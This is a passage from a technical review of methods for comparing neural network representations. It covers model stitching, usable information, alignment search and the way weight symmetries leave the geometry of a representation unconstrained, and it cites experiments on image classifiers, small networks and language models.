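Processing can therefore increase usable information, as taking absolute values does in the rotated version of the layer, although it can never increase mutual information.

### Why a stitch is needed in each direction

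The framework connects to stitching through a conditional quantity, I_V(Z₂ → Y | Z₁), the usable information about Y that Z₂ adds for someone who already has Z₁. Let Z₁ be the sender's representation and Z₂ the receiver's. Let V contain only the receiver's later layers, applied either to Z₂ directly or to Z₁ through an allowed stitch. Almudévar and Ortega prove that

I_V(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = max(0, L_stitched − L_receiver),

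where L_stitched is the loss with the best allowed stitch and L_receiver is the receiver's loss on its own activations. Training a stitch on the task is thus a way to estimate this gap. A badly trained stitch makes the gap look larger than it is.

Suppose the inputs are red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares in equal numbers. One network represents both colour and shape, and another represents only shape. For each task, each network has the best later layers that its representation allows. The gaps in bits are as follows.

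| Task | From the colour-and-shape network into the shape network | From the shape network into the colour-and-shape network |
|---|---|---|
| Name the shape | 0 | 0 |
| Name the colour | 0 | 1 |
| Name both | 0 | 1 |

The zeros in the middle column are not evidence that the shape network represents colour, because it cannot name colours with its own activations either and so does no worse with borrowed ones. Its lack of colour information lowers accuracy only in the other direction, when the other network uses its activations. Almudévar and Ortega therefore take the lower of the two accuracy ratios as the score. When the task is to name both properties, the shape network gets 50 per cent right by guessing the colour. The ratios are 0.5/0.5 = 1 and 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the score is 0.5.

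The same asymmetry arises between neighbouring layers of one network. The computation the network already performs from one layer to the next is a perfect stitch, provided the allowed stitches include it. A perfect stitch back may not exist, because the computation may have discarded information.

The example also shows that similarity depends on the task, since the two networks are equivalent for naming shapes but not for naming both shape and colour. Naming the shape is the coarser task, because dropping the colour from the full label gives the answer. Two networks that are functionally similar on a fine-grained task are also similar on any coarser version of it, because the same stitches still work and the labels are merged only at the output. Similarity on a coarser task does not guarantee similarity on a finer one. The most fine-grained task is reconstructing the input, and Almudévar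 and Ortega define two representations as similar in themselves, rather than for some purpose, when they are equivalent for that task.

### What the experiments found

Almudévar and Ortega tested the framework on 58 image classifiers with 14 architectures, making 12,459 comparisons between layers. They compared fully connected networks only with each other, and convolutional networks only with each other. The difference between the two directions was most often near zero, but in many pairs it was large.

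To test the effect of the task, they used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. They kept the networks fixed and trained new output layers for the groups. Similarity was almost always higher on the 20 groups than on the 100 classes. They attribute the rare exceptions to noise in training, but the theorem does not strictly cover accuracy ratios. Two networks can be equally accurate on the classes but not on the groups, if one confuses classes within a group and the other confuses classes across groups.

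They also measured how much of one representation's variance a map from the other could reconstruct. As this share approached 1, so did the probability that the networks were functionally similar (an accuracy ratio above 0.95). But pairs with low reconstruction scores were often functionally similar too, since a network can discard or rearrange a great deal of information that its task does not require.

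Among fully connected networks, CKA and RSA correlated closely with the share of variance that a rotation with overall scaling could reconstruct (R² of 0.94 and 0.91), and SVCCA less closely (0.65). This is only an observed correlation, whereas Harvey and colleagues derived CKA from linear readouts. The experiments included no transformers or language models.

### Swapping part of a representation

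A stitch replaces all of the receiver's activations, so it cannot show whether two networks share a particular quantity, such as a running count. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) presents a method that exchanges only part of the activations. The steps below apply it to two networks that have learned to read a series of items and a trigger token, then output one response token per item followed by an end token.

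1. Run the target network on a series of 3 items and the source network on a series of 7. Just after the trigger, record their activations, h_t and h_s.
2. Multiply each by that network's own matrix, R_t or R_s, which consists of a rotation and an overall scaling.
3. Overwrite the first k coordinates of the target's rotated activations with those of the source.
4. Undo the target's rotation and let the target continue. Its new activations are R_t⁻¹[(I − D)R_t h_t + D R_s h_s], where D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero.
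5. Check whether the target now produces 7 responses, as it should if those coordinates hold the count.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials with the predicted output. Training adjusts only the two matrices to maximize this accuracy. Swaps are made from each network to the other and between two inputs to the same network, so the same pair of matrices has to work in all four directions.

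Grant trained small recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one token to the next, and two-layer transformers. All of them solved their number tasks more than 99.99 per cent of the time. For the first layer, which turns each token into a vector, the accuracy was above 0.99 between every pair of architectures trained on the counting task. It was only 0.555 when one of the networks was trained on a variant of the task that uses the same token for items and responses. This is expected, because a token's vector in that variant cannot indicate whether to count up or down.

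The method also distinguished between uses of number. In recurrent networks trained on sums, the count from the item task could stand in for the number of operations remaining much better than for the running total. Grant considers this consistent with the networks encoding numbers used in calculation differently from numbers used to keep track of a quantity.

Two networks can get a low score even if they work the same way. For the transformers' hidden states, the accuracy was low even between two networks trained on the same task, while CKA and RSA gave higher values, which Grant suspects are overestimates. Earlier work had found that such transformers recount the items at every step instead of storing the count. Both networks could therefore be doing the same thing, with no stored count in those hidden states to swap.

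The most useful result for judging stitching is its comparison with Model Alignment Search. Model Alignment Search had to swap about 4 dimensions to transfer the networks' behaviour, but a stitch worked almost perfectly with a map of rank 2. Grant explains that a stitch overwrites everything in the receiver, so it needs only one workable set of activations for each required output. It may also build that set from parts of the sender's activations that do not affect the sender's own behaviour. Stitching also indicated more similarity than Model Alignment Search between networks trained on different number tasks. Grant acknowledges that the tasks are contrived and that even Model Alignment Search does not guarantee that the exchanged part is free of inactive information.

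### Stitches between networks that use different cues

If a stitch needs only one workable set of activations per output, it might succeed between networks that have little in common. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that this happens. They placed handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit, so that either colour or shape identified the label. They stitched a network trained to classify by colour into one trained to classify by shape. At every layer they tried, the combined network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

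The colour network had seen digits in training, so its activations might have contained some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain coloured images and a receiver on grey digits, and used only plain colours to train and test the stitch. On its own, the receiver classified 99.0 per cent of grey digits correctly. The stitched network classified 100 per cent of the plain colours correctly at every layer, although the images contained no shapes.

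Smith and colleagues even managed without a sender. They generated clusters of random vectors, one per class, and stitched them into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Accuracy was below 5 per cent at the two earliest stitching points, 97 per cent at the next and 100 per cent after that. The network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs was 76 per cent. They conclude that stitching accuracy depends mostly on how well the sender's activations separate into clusters. In a similar test on digits, accuracy fell as they blurred the clusters. Some stitches did fail. When they stitched a network trained on pictures with misleading textures into the ordinary ImageNet network, accuracy never exceeded 49 per cent.

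The plain-colour and random-vector tests train the stitch on a task the receiver never learned, so they show more about what a stitch can do than about how it behaves in ordinary use. The experiment with coloured digits is closer to normal practice. Its result is also correct by the definition of usable information, because when colour and shape both determine the label, each network has all the information needed to predict it. The networks would differ on a finer task, such as naming both colour and shape on images where the two vary independently. A test of that kind is needed to find out whether two networks will react alike to unfamiliar images.

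Two representations can give the same loss on the original task and still hold different information about the label. Suppose there are two equally common labels, colour indicates the wrong one in 10 per cent of images, and shape independently does so in 10 per cent. A network that uses only colour and a network that uses only shape each have a loss of 0.47 bits. A stitch that translates each colour into the corresponding shape, or each shape into the corresponding colour, leaves this loss unchanged. But a predictor with both cues would have a loss of 0.26 bits, so each representation has information about the label that the other lacks. The stitching formula cannot detect this difference because its family of predictors never combines the two representations. Almudévar and Ortega also state that, with unrestricted stitches and the best possible later layers, perfect stitching in both directions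 is equivalent to having the same information about the label. The example shows that this equivalence needs a further condition, such as that the networks make no errors.

### Keeping the stitch honest

Balogh and Jelasity repeated the layer-matching check with ten convolutional networks (ResNets) and ten vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They also ran it within a single network, where the right match for a layer is the layer itself. Random guessing would find the right layer about 12.5 per cent of the time for the ResNets and 8.3 per cent for the transformers.

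| Measure | Same network, ResNet (%) | Same network, transformer (%) | Two networks, ResNet (%) | Two networks, transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching, task-loss matching | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Stitching, direct matching | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |

With task-loss matching, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Near-ties may partly explain this, because many pairs of layers had ratios close to 1. More seriously, Balogh and Jelasity also found that task-loss matching usually produced unusual activations that happened to elicit the right labels. They trained a detector for each layer to recognise activations unlike those the layer normally produces, and in most cases it distinguished the stitched activations from the receiver's own, often perfectly. They recommend direct matching because it produced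 normal-looking activations whenever it indicated high similarity. On transformers, though, direct matching did little better than chance between networks.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, changed the training images instead. They replaced each image with random noise, adjusted until it produced almost the same activations in the sender as the original. They trained the stitch on these altered images, using the receiver's response to each one as the target, and tested it on ordinary images. If both networks rely on the same cues, the receiver responds to an altered image much as it does to the original, and the stitch can learn a sensible translation. But if the receiver relies on something the sender ignores, its responses to the altered images do not predict its responses to ordinary ones.

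They tested this on a sender that had learned to classify photographs by a few coloured pixels planted in them. Ordinary stitching into a normal network gave high similarity in the deep layers, even with direct matching, so Balogh and Jelasity's remedy does not solve this problem. With the altered images, similarity quickly dropped to chance. Altering the images did not have this effect when the stitch learned from the correct labels, because the labels contain no information about how the receiver responds. Athanasiadis and colleagues concede that there is no independent standard of functional similarity to check their results against. They also found that the versions that gave the highest similarity on transformers were more likely to exploit cues that neither network had learned.

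### How powerful the map may be

All these stitches are affine. A more powerful map could translate more, but it could also do computation that the sender has not done. Suppose a sender gives every input different activations, as even an untrained network may do. Then some function maps those activations exactly to the receiver's. If any map is allowed, this sender can be stitched perfectly into any receiver, and success shows only that the sender gives different inputs different activations.

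Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a related result for methods that align a network with a hypothetical algorithm, on which Model Alignment Search builds. They show that if the map between activations and the algorithm's variables can be any invertible function, every network that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with every algorithm for it. The theorem also assumes that

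- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are
- each layer gives different activations for different inputs
- at each layer, some set of activations produces each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

An unrestricted map can use the activations as labels for the inputs and rearrange them so that some coordinates hold whatever the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

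In their experiments, however, they did learn such maps, and the maps worked on held-out examples. One task was to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The hypothetical algorithm first works out the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, swaps had the predicted effect in 100 per cent of cases, even in untrained language models, which cannot do the task. With a linear map, accuracy rose during training along with the model's own performance, and came close to perfect only at the end. In a different task, a nonlinear map achieved more than 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network. For one algorithm, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every map they tried, and they attribute this to the maps still not being powerful enough.

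Restricting the map avoids this problem, but a restricted map can miss content that both networks have. Suppose one network stores the time of day as a number from 0 to 24 and another stores it as a position on a clock face. An affine stitch can only place the times along a straight line, so it can't turn the numbers into positions on the clock face and would miss the shared content. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly.

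A more powerful map finds content that the sender has not computed. Suppose a receiver needs a neuron that is positive for A and D and negative for B and C. From the original four-input layer, an affine stitch can produce the right sign for at most three of the four inputs, while a stitch with two ReLU neurons can get all four right. But the ReLU stitch computes the property itself, from the two signs that the sender represents.

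Almudévar and Ortega welcome the choice of family because it lets researchers decide what "similar" should mean for their purpose. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose, and point out that an earlier debate about how powerful a readout should be ended without a solution. Until a principled way is found, a score means little without knowing which family of maps was used. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from an untrained network as a baseline, to estimate how much the stitch learns by itself. Comparing maps of different power is also informative. In the sentence task, the map needed for perfect alignment became simpler during training, which a single score from the most powerful map would not have shown.

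## Does the shape of a representation reveal the function computed?

RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance depend only on the shape of a representation, meaning the distances or inner products between the representations of different inputs. A difference in shape is evidence of a difference in function only if the function constrains the shape. The compensating-weights argument shows that the function cannot fully determine the shape, because a later layer can undo a stretch. It does not show how much the shape can vary without changing the function, or how much of that freedom remains after training.

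### All the solutions of a linear network

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out the full extent of this freedom for the simplest network with a hidden layer. The network computes W₂W₁x, without a nonlinearity, and its hidden representation is W₁x. As in the compensating-weights argument, W₂ can undo any invertible linear change to the hidden layer. When the inputs vary in ways irrelevant to the task, the hidden layer can also carry this variation, as long as W₂ keeps it out of the output. The paper derives a formula for every pair of weight matrices that achieves the lowest possible training error.

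The formula allows the hidden activations to take almost any shape. For a task in which the network had to place items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found optimal weights that made the hidden activations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. The distances between the items' activations were unrelated to the hierarchy, but the outputs were as good as before.

It is easier to show the converse, that networks with equal representations can compute different functions. Changing W₂ while keeping W₁ fixed changes the output but leaves the hidden layer the same. For example, two networks could share the original four-input layer, with one outputting the first neuron's value and the other outputting the second's.

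*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that similarity on a fine-grained task carries over to coarser ones. This theorem still holds, because it concerns what suitable later layers could read out, not what the actual later layers compute.

### Why noise in the weights removes most of the freedom

Braun and colleagues divide the optimal solutions into a general class and three narrower ones. In the table, the size of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

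| Solutions | What they minimise besides the training error | Do the training data fix the shape? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | Size of the combined map W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the activations plus size of W₂ | Yes |
| Minimum weight norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Yes |

Noise in the inputs favours the least-squares class, and noise in the weights favours the minimum-representation-norm class. The four-input example shows why only noise in the weights constrains the representation's shape. Suppose a linear network receives A to D as the points (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and must output the two numbers it receives. In the original version, W₁ and W₂ are both the identity matrix. In the stretched version, W₁ multiplies the first number by 10 and W₂ divides it by 10.

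Input noise adds the same error in both versions, because W₂W₁ is the identity in each, but noise in the weights affects them differently. The activations multiply any error in W₂, and W₂ multiplies any error in W₁, so large activations and large readout weights both increase the output error. If every weight has independent noise of variance s², the expected squared error rises by 8s² in the original version and by about 204s² in the stretched one, plus a small term that is the same for both. The rotated version also gives 8s². No solution has a smaller increase, and with two hidden neurons only rotations and reflections of the original match it. A network that is as robust as possible to this noise must therefore arrange the four inputs in a square.

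In general, the minimum-representation-norm solutions differ only by a rotation or reflection. The formula for these solutions implies that the matrix of inner products between hidden activations is the square root of the matrix of inner products between outputs. So we can tell from the shape which inputs receive similar outputs, but not what those outputs are. For example, swapping a classifier's "cat" and "dog" outputs changes its function but leaves both matrices unchanged.

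Braun and colleagues also applied common similarity measures to networks along random walks through the solutions. RSA scores fluctuated when either network came from the unconstrained classes and stayed constant when both had minimum norm. But the two minimum-norm classes generally have different shapes, so comparing a network from one with a network from the other gave an imperfect score even when both computed the same function. The accuracy of a linear regression from one network's activations to another's depended mainly on the networks' classes, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function. Allowing any linear map therefore doesn't solve the problem, because one network may carry irrelevant input variation that the other has discarded.

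Good performance on new data does not constrain the shape either. Braun and colleagues prove that solutions with the lowest possible error on a second dataset can still have almost any hidden representation.

They repeated some of this with a ReLU network of 1,024 hidden neurons trained on handwritten digits. They adjusted its weights until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted labels for the whole training set stayed the same. This preserved the labels but not necessarily the function. However, changes that preserved the function exactly could also produce a similarity matrix that no longer reflected the task. Most of these function-preserving changes made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights, as the linear theory suggests.

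### Adding, duplicating and scaling features

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. They consider changes to the weights that preserve the output for every possible input. A feature here is one neuron's responses to the chosen inputs. The many changes they list affect the features in only three ways.

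- Adding introduces a neuron with a readout weight of zero, or a group of neurons whose contributions to the output cancel.
- Duplicating replaces a neuron with several copies that share its readout weight.
- Scaling multiplies a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and divides its readout weight by α.

The matrix of inner products between inputs is a sum with one term per neuron. Adding a neuron adds a term, making k copies of a neuron multiplies its term by k, and scaling its activation by α multiplies the term by α². Theiss and colleagues split this sum into an essential part, from features that the function depends on, and an auxiliary part, from features whose effects on the output are zero or cancel out. Every version of the network must include the essential features in some form. In a ReLU network, scaling can give each term any positive weight, so auxiliary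 features can dominate the representation's shape without affecting the output.

Scaling neurons doesn't change CCA or the soft-matching score, and duplicating them doesn't change CCA. Measures based on distances are sensitive to both operations. Adding a neuron can change any of these scores, even if its readout weight is zero.

A wider network has room for more added and duplicated neurons, so its representation can take more shapes without changing the function it computes. Theiss and colleagues measure this freedom in ReLU networks by finding the range of correlations the representation can have with a fixed reference shape, such as one from brain recordings. Each extra neuron widens this range up to a limit that is the same for every function.

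If no input is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights allowed, the limits are −1 and 1 for any reference. For P inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 neurons beyond the minimum are always enough to reach these limits. That is 4,949 extra neurons for 100 images and 499,499 for 1,000, so the guarantee is mainly relevant to small sets of inputs, although a few neurons can still change the score a great deal.

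### The XOR example

Theiss and colleagues demonstrate this with XOR, the function that outputs "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. With 1 for on and −1 for off, the possible inputs are the four points A to D, and XOR outputs "yes" for B and C. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU neurons from random starting weights. The 296 that reached a loss near zero fell into six types in two families.

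Let u = (x₂ − x₁)/√2 and v = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. A network from the first family computes

2 ReLU(u) − ReLU(u + 1.41) + 0.71,

and one from the second computes

ReLU(v + 1.41) − 2 ReLU(v) − 0.71.

A positive output means "yes".

| Input | Hidden activations, first network | Hidden activations, second network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (2.83, 1.41) | −0.71 |
| B (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1.41, 0) | 0.71 |
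| C (−1, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) | (1.41, 0) | 0.71 |
| D (−1, −1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 0) | −0.71 |

For the pairs AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD, the inner products are 0, 4, 2, 0, 0 and 4 in the first network and 4, 4, 0, 2, 0 and 0 in the second. The correlation between these two sets is −0.03, although the networks give the same outputs on all four inputs. The networks compute different functions, since at (0, 0), which is not a training input, the first gives −0.71 and the second 0.71.

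We can add a third neuron, ReLU(v + 1.41), to the first network, copied from the second network but with a readout weight of zero. The first network's output stays the same for every input, but its correlation with the second network rises from −0.03 to 0.69. Tripling the new neuron's incoming weights and bias raises the correlation to 0.99. The first network now has almost the same shape as the second, which computes a different function, and a correlation of only 0.08 with its own earlier shape.

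### When small weights restore a unique shape

A preference for small weights can remove this freedom. Among the ReLU networks that compute a given function, those with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases don't contain the borrowed neuron, because it would add to the sum without affecting the output. For a neuron that contributes to the output, let p be the length of its vector of incoming weights and bias, and q the size of its readout weight. The function fixes only the product pq, and p² + q² is smallest when p and q are equal. The neuron's term in the matrix of inner products then has a weight of pq. Each feature therefore counts towards the shape in proportion to its contribution to the function, and duplicating a neuron does not change the total.

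For the XOR networks, Theiss and colleagues show that this rule gives each function a unique shape, which stays the same however many neurons the network has. The correlation between the two networks above returns to −0.03.

The rule does not always give a unique answer. A "tent" function that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1 can be written as ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), or as the same sum with −x in place of x. Both versions can reach the same minimum norm, but at x = 2 all three neurons are active in the first version and none in the second. With three to five neurons there are two minimum-norm shapes, and with six or more there is a continuous range. Theiss and colleagues exclude such cases by also requiring the contributions of the essential features to be linearly independent in a specific sense.

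A more practical limitation is that the theorem compares networks that already compute the same function, but training also determines which function a network computes. The two most common XOR types, which made up 171 of the 296 networks, compute |u| − 0.71 and 0.71 − |v|. Both produce the outputs in the table with a minimum squared norm of 4, excluding the output bias, compared with 7.46 for the other four types. One maps A and D to the same point and keeps B and C apart, while the other does the reverse, and the correlation between their tables of distances is −0.79. Small weights therefore do not guarantee that networks trained on the same data will have representations with similar shapes.

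### Hard features take up little variance

These constructions show what is possible. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann studied what ordinary training produces. They trained networks with 32 binary inputs to compute two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on, which is XOR extended to four inputs. The remaining inputs were noise. The trained networks computed both features perfectly on held-out data.

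The comparison used the last hidden layer, where each output is a linear readout, so both features have the same role from that point on. To measure how strongly the layer represents each feature, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations from the feature's value in *Representation biases*. The easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent. If each feature occupied a single direction in two such networks, CKA would give the hard one about a hundredth of the easy one's weight.

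The network used the small signal to compute its answers. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the hard feature's direction, the network's answers for that feature flipped, while its answers for the easy feature did not. This took a smaller shift than flipping the answers for the easy feature. But when they kept only the two largest principal components, the network still got the easy feature right every time and did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature.

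To see how this affects comparisons, they trained five networks on each of many pairs of features and compared them using RSA. By this measure, two networks that computed the same pair of hard features were less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only easy features from the same inputs. A researcher using RSA to find the network that computes the same function would therefore have chosen the wrong one. RSA with cosine distances gave similar results.

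Easy features take up more variance partly because networks usually learn them first, and features learned first tend to take up more variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest of the gap arises because a hard feature can be computed in several ways, each with its own intermediate results. XOR, for example, can be computed as "either but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Lampinen and colleagues therefore also measured the variance explained by all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs, which captures any intermediate result computed from those inputs alone. When they used this broader measure and trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

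The low score between two hard-feature networks may therefore reflect a real difference in how they reach the answer, even though it is misleading as evidence about the function they compute.

Difficulty is not the only influence on how much variance a feature takes up. Features present in 10 per cent of the examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50 per cent, and in transformers, features the model had to output earlier tended to take up more. There were also exceptions. Residual convolutional networks represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although they learned colour first. Simpler networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout (randomly silencing neurons during training) slightly favoured the hard feature by the end of training. No fixed correction for difficulty would work in all these cases.

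Giving every direction equal weight would not work either. *Representation biases* points out that only two directions in the last hidden layer of this simple network can affect its two outputs, so equal weighting would mostly measure noise.

Variance does affect later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the trained network's representations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. This supports Kornblith and colleagues' argument that stretching affects what a readout learns, but it does not show that variance is a good guide to what the network already computes.

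### Does training choose an informative shape?

The main defence of shape-based comparison is that the solutions found by training are not arbitrary. Networks are not normally trained to give their representations a chosen shape, and gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights, especially when it starts from small ones. Practical constraints may also rule out some solutions whose shape is unrelated to their function. *Representation biases* gives the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which allows any calculation on encrypted data without decrypting them. A network that worked this way would have a shape with no obvious relation to its function, but such calculations are too slow for many practical uses.

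The clearest support comes from small recurrent networks. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained 40 of them to add up one of two noisy signals, with a cue indicating which. They used four scales of starting weights, with ten random starts at each scale. All 40 networks learned the same kind of solution, in which activity moves along a line of nearly stationary points, and a linear map could predict any network's activity from any other's almost perfectly.

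Qian and Pehlevan, however, found other solutions by penalising new networks when their activity could linearly predict an earlier network's activity. The resulting networks did the same task with oscillating activity. Such alternative solutions performed better than the usual ones in some difficult conditions outside the training range. Qian and Pehlevan could not use CKA or RSA as the penalty, because a network can keep the old solution and still bring either score close to zero by adding irrelevant activity, much like the features Theiss and colleagues added.

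Ordinary training does not always converge on one solution either. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes several tasks on which networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports the same for networks trained to switch between rhythms, and warns against drawing conclusions from a single training run.

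Even when representations do converge in shape, only part of the function may be responsible. *Representation biases* suggests that networks may be converging mainly on the easiest features, which dominate every representation whether or not they matter most. It also considers a more optimistic possibility, that efficiency, learning or the demands of the task limit which representations are feasible.

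A preference for efficient solutions does not always make the largest signals the most informative, because it also matters which kind of efficiency is preferred. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied a linear recurrent network that receives a number and must output it after a delay. Keeping the weights small favours holding the number in one direction, aligned with the output, whereas keeping the activity small favours passing it through a chain of many directions and amplifying it shortly before the output is due. In the second case, the directions with the most variance are not the ones with the most influence on the output. The need for robustness to noise in the activity limits how far a network can go towards this second solution. In recordings they cite from an area of motor cortex, low-variance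 directions similarly have an outsized influence on behaviour.

### Evidence from larger models

There is little evidence on whether large trained models meet the noise or norm conditions. Braun and colleagues leave this question to future studies, both for networks used in practice and for brains. Theiss and colleagues prove their theorems for a single hidden layer and do not claim to have found every way two networks can compute the same function. For a model's final layer, identifiability theory constrains the representation only up to an invertible linear map, so it does not determine the distances.

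One argument for expecting large models to converge is that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Theiss and colleagues reply that developers also make models larger as tasks become harder, and each added neuron gives a model more ways to implement the same function. The number of possible implementations therefore need not shrink unless something else, such as a preference for small weights, restricts it.

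Research on language models has so far addressed related questions. In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found that models with similar representations did not always make similar predictions, and that the results depended on the choice of representation. *Representation biases* cites evidence that linear features dominate the representations of large language models, which also represent many nonlinear features weakly. That suggests the variance bias persists at scale, but it doesn't show whether the models have minimum norm.

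A more direct test would be to rescale parts of a large model without changing its function, for example the paired weight matrices in its attention heads, and then add noise to the weights. If some rescaling made the model more tolerant of noise, the original weights would not be the most robust ones that compute the same function. The uniqueness results for linear networks would then give no reason to treat the shape of the model's representations as a guide to its function.

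## Can a comparison show that two models use the same strategy?

A network's function determines neither the shape of its representations nor its strategy, yet many people who compare models want to know about strategy. If two language models answer a question differently and their activations also differ, this does not by itself show that they reasoned in different ways.

### From different outputs to different strategies

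Spelled out, the argument has four steps.

1. Two networks give different outputs for the same inputs.
2. Their representations must therefore differ at some layer.
3. A similarity measure gives a low score at one of the layers.
4. The networks therefore use different strategies, and this explains the different outputs.

As Klabunde and colleagues explain, step 2 is sound unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But step 4 does not follow from step 3. A low score may come from something that doesn't affect the output, such as a neuron with a readout weight of zero. A difference that does affect the output may still not be a difference in strategy. Suppose two programs both look for duplicates by sorting a list and comparing neighbours, but a fault makes one read every 7 as a 1. Given the list 1, 7, the faulty program reports a duplicate and the other does not.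 Their sorted lists also differ, but they follow the same procedure. Two language models might likewise answer a question by the same steps and differ only in the facts they have learned.

To get from step 3 to step 4, a researcher needs two things that a similarity score doesn't provide. The first is evidence, for instance from a causal intervention, that the measured difference causes the difference in outputs. The second is some description of the two strategies, without which the researcher can't say that the difference is one of strategy.

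### The limit set by the data-processing inequality

Information theory puts a limit on what any score can reveal. Let S stand for whether two networks share a strategy, and let m be the score computed from their representations, R and R′. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, then states that

I(S; m) ≤ I(S; R, R′),

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Whatever the formula for the score, it cannot reveal more about the strategies than the two matrices do.

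The matrices may contain little information about strategy. If a researcher records the two duplicate-checking programs, sorting and tallying, only at the last step, where each holds just a "yes" or a "no", the right-hand side is zero. If the researcher records the sorted list and the finished tally instead, the matrices do differ, but a measure of what information is present doesn't detect the difference, so the left-hand side is zero.

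Real scores would usually fall in between. Suppose half of all pairs share a strategy, and a score is high for 80 per cent of those pairs and for 40 per cent of the rest. The score provides about 0.12 bits of the 1 bit needed to settle the question. A high score raises the probability of a shared strategy from 50 to 67 per cent, and a low score reduces it to 25 per cent. Estimating these rates for an actual measure would require many pairs of networks whose strategies were already known.

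Scores can still be useful despite the inequality, because nobody can read a strategy off a matrix with millions of entries, and a score may make some of the information easier to use. The inequality also does not cover new data, so running the networks on other inputs, examining their weights or changing their activations can all provide information that the original matrices lacked.

### Four combinations of behaviour and score

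| Behaviour on the test inputs | Score | What this supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | High | Neither the outputs nor the measure registers a large difference on these inputs | Whether the strategies differ in a way the measure ignores, or would give different outputs on harder inputs |
| Same | Low | The representations differ in a way the measure registers | Whether the difference has any effect on the output, and whether it reflects a different strategy |
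| Different | High | The networks differ at another layer, in the final classification layer, or in a way the measure ignores or gives little weight | Whether the strategies differ |
| Different | Low | The representations differ at this layer | Whether this difference causes the different outputs, and whether it is one of strategy |

A high similarity score suggests a flaw in the comparison only when the two models behave differently. In that case, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference in behaviour, the researcher has chosen the wrong layer or an unsuitable measure.

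People are most likely to over-interpret the last row. The different outputs already implied that the networks differ at some layer, so the low score adds only that this layer is one of them.

### Sixteen language models and 800 problems

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for a link between representations and reasoning in 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 200 problems each from tests of mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. For every problem, they recorded each layer's activations at the last token of the question and whether the model answered correctly. Their main comparisons cover all 91 pairs of 14 models. They used the other two models, the largest, to check the effect of scale.

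| Linear CKA, averaged over pairs of models | | |
|---|---|---|
| By difficulty | Hard problems (0 to 4 of the 14 models correct): 0.897 | Easy problems (10 to 14 correct): 0.830 |
| By stage | Layers before the decision: 0.875 | Layers after it: 0.274 |
| By agreement | Problems the pair answered differently: 0.951 | Problems the pair answered alike: 0.906 |
| By correctness | Both wrong: 0.959 | Both right: 0.897 |

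The models were more alike on the problems that most of them failed than on the problems that nearly all of them solved. One would expect the opposite if similar representations meant similar reasoning. Adding the two largest models hardly changed the result, with scores of 0.901 on hard problems and 0.839 on easy ones. Usama and Chang also considered whether agreement on the answer was producing the high scores, but 83 of the 91 pairs of models had a higher CKA on the problems they answered differently.

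They conclude that language models converge in how they process inputs, but not in how they reason about them. They suggest that attention is more diffuse on hard problems, which makes the models' activations more alike. Attention was more diffuse on harder problems in the six models they tested, but this is only a correlation.

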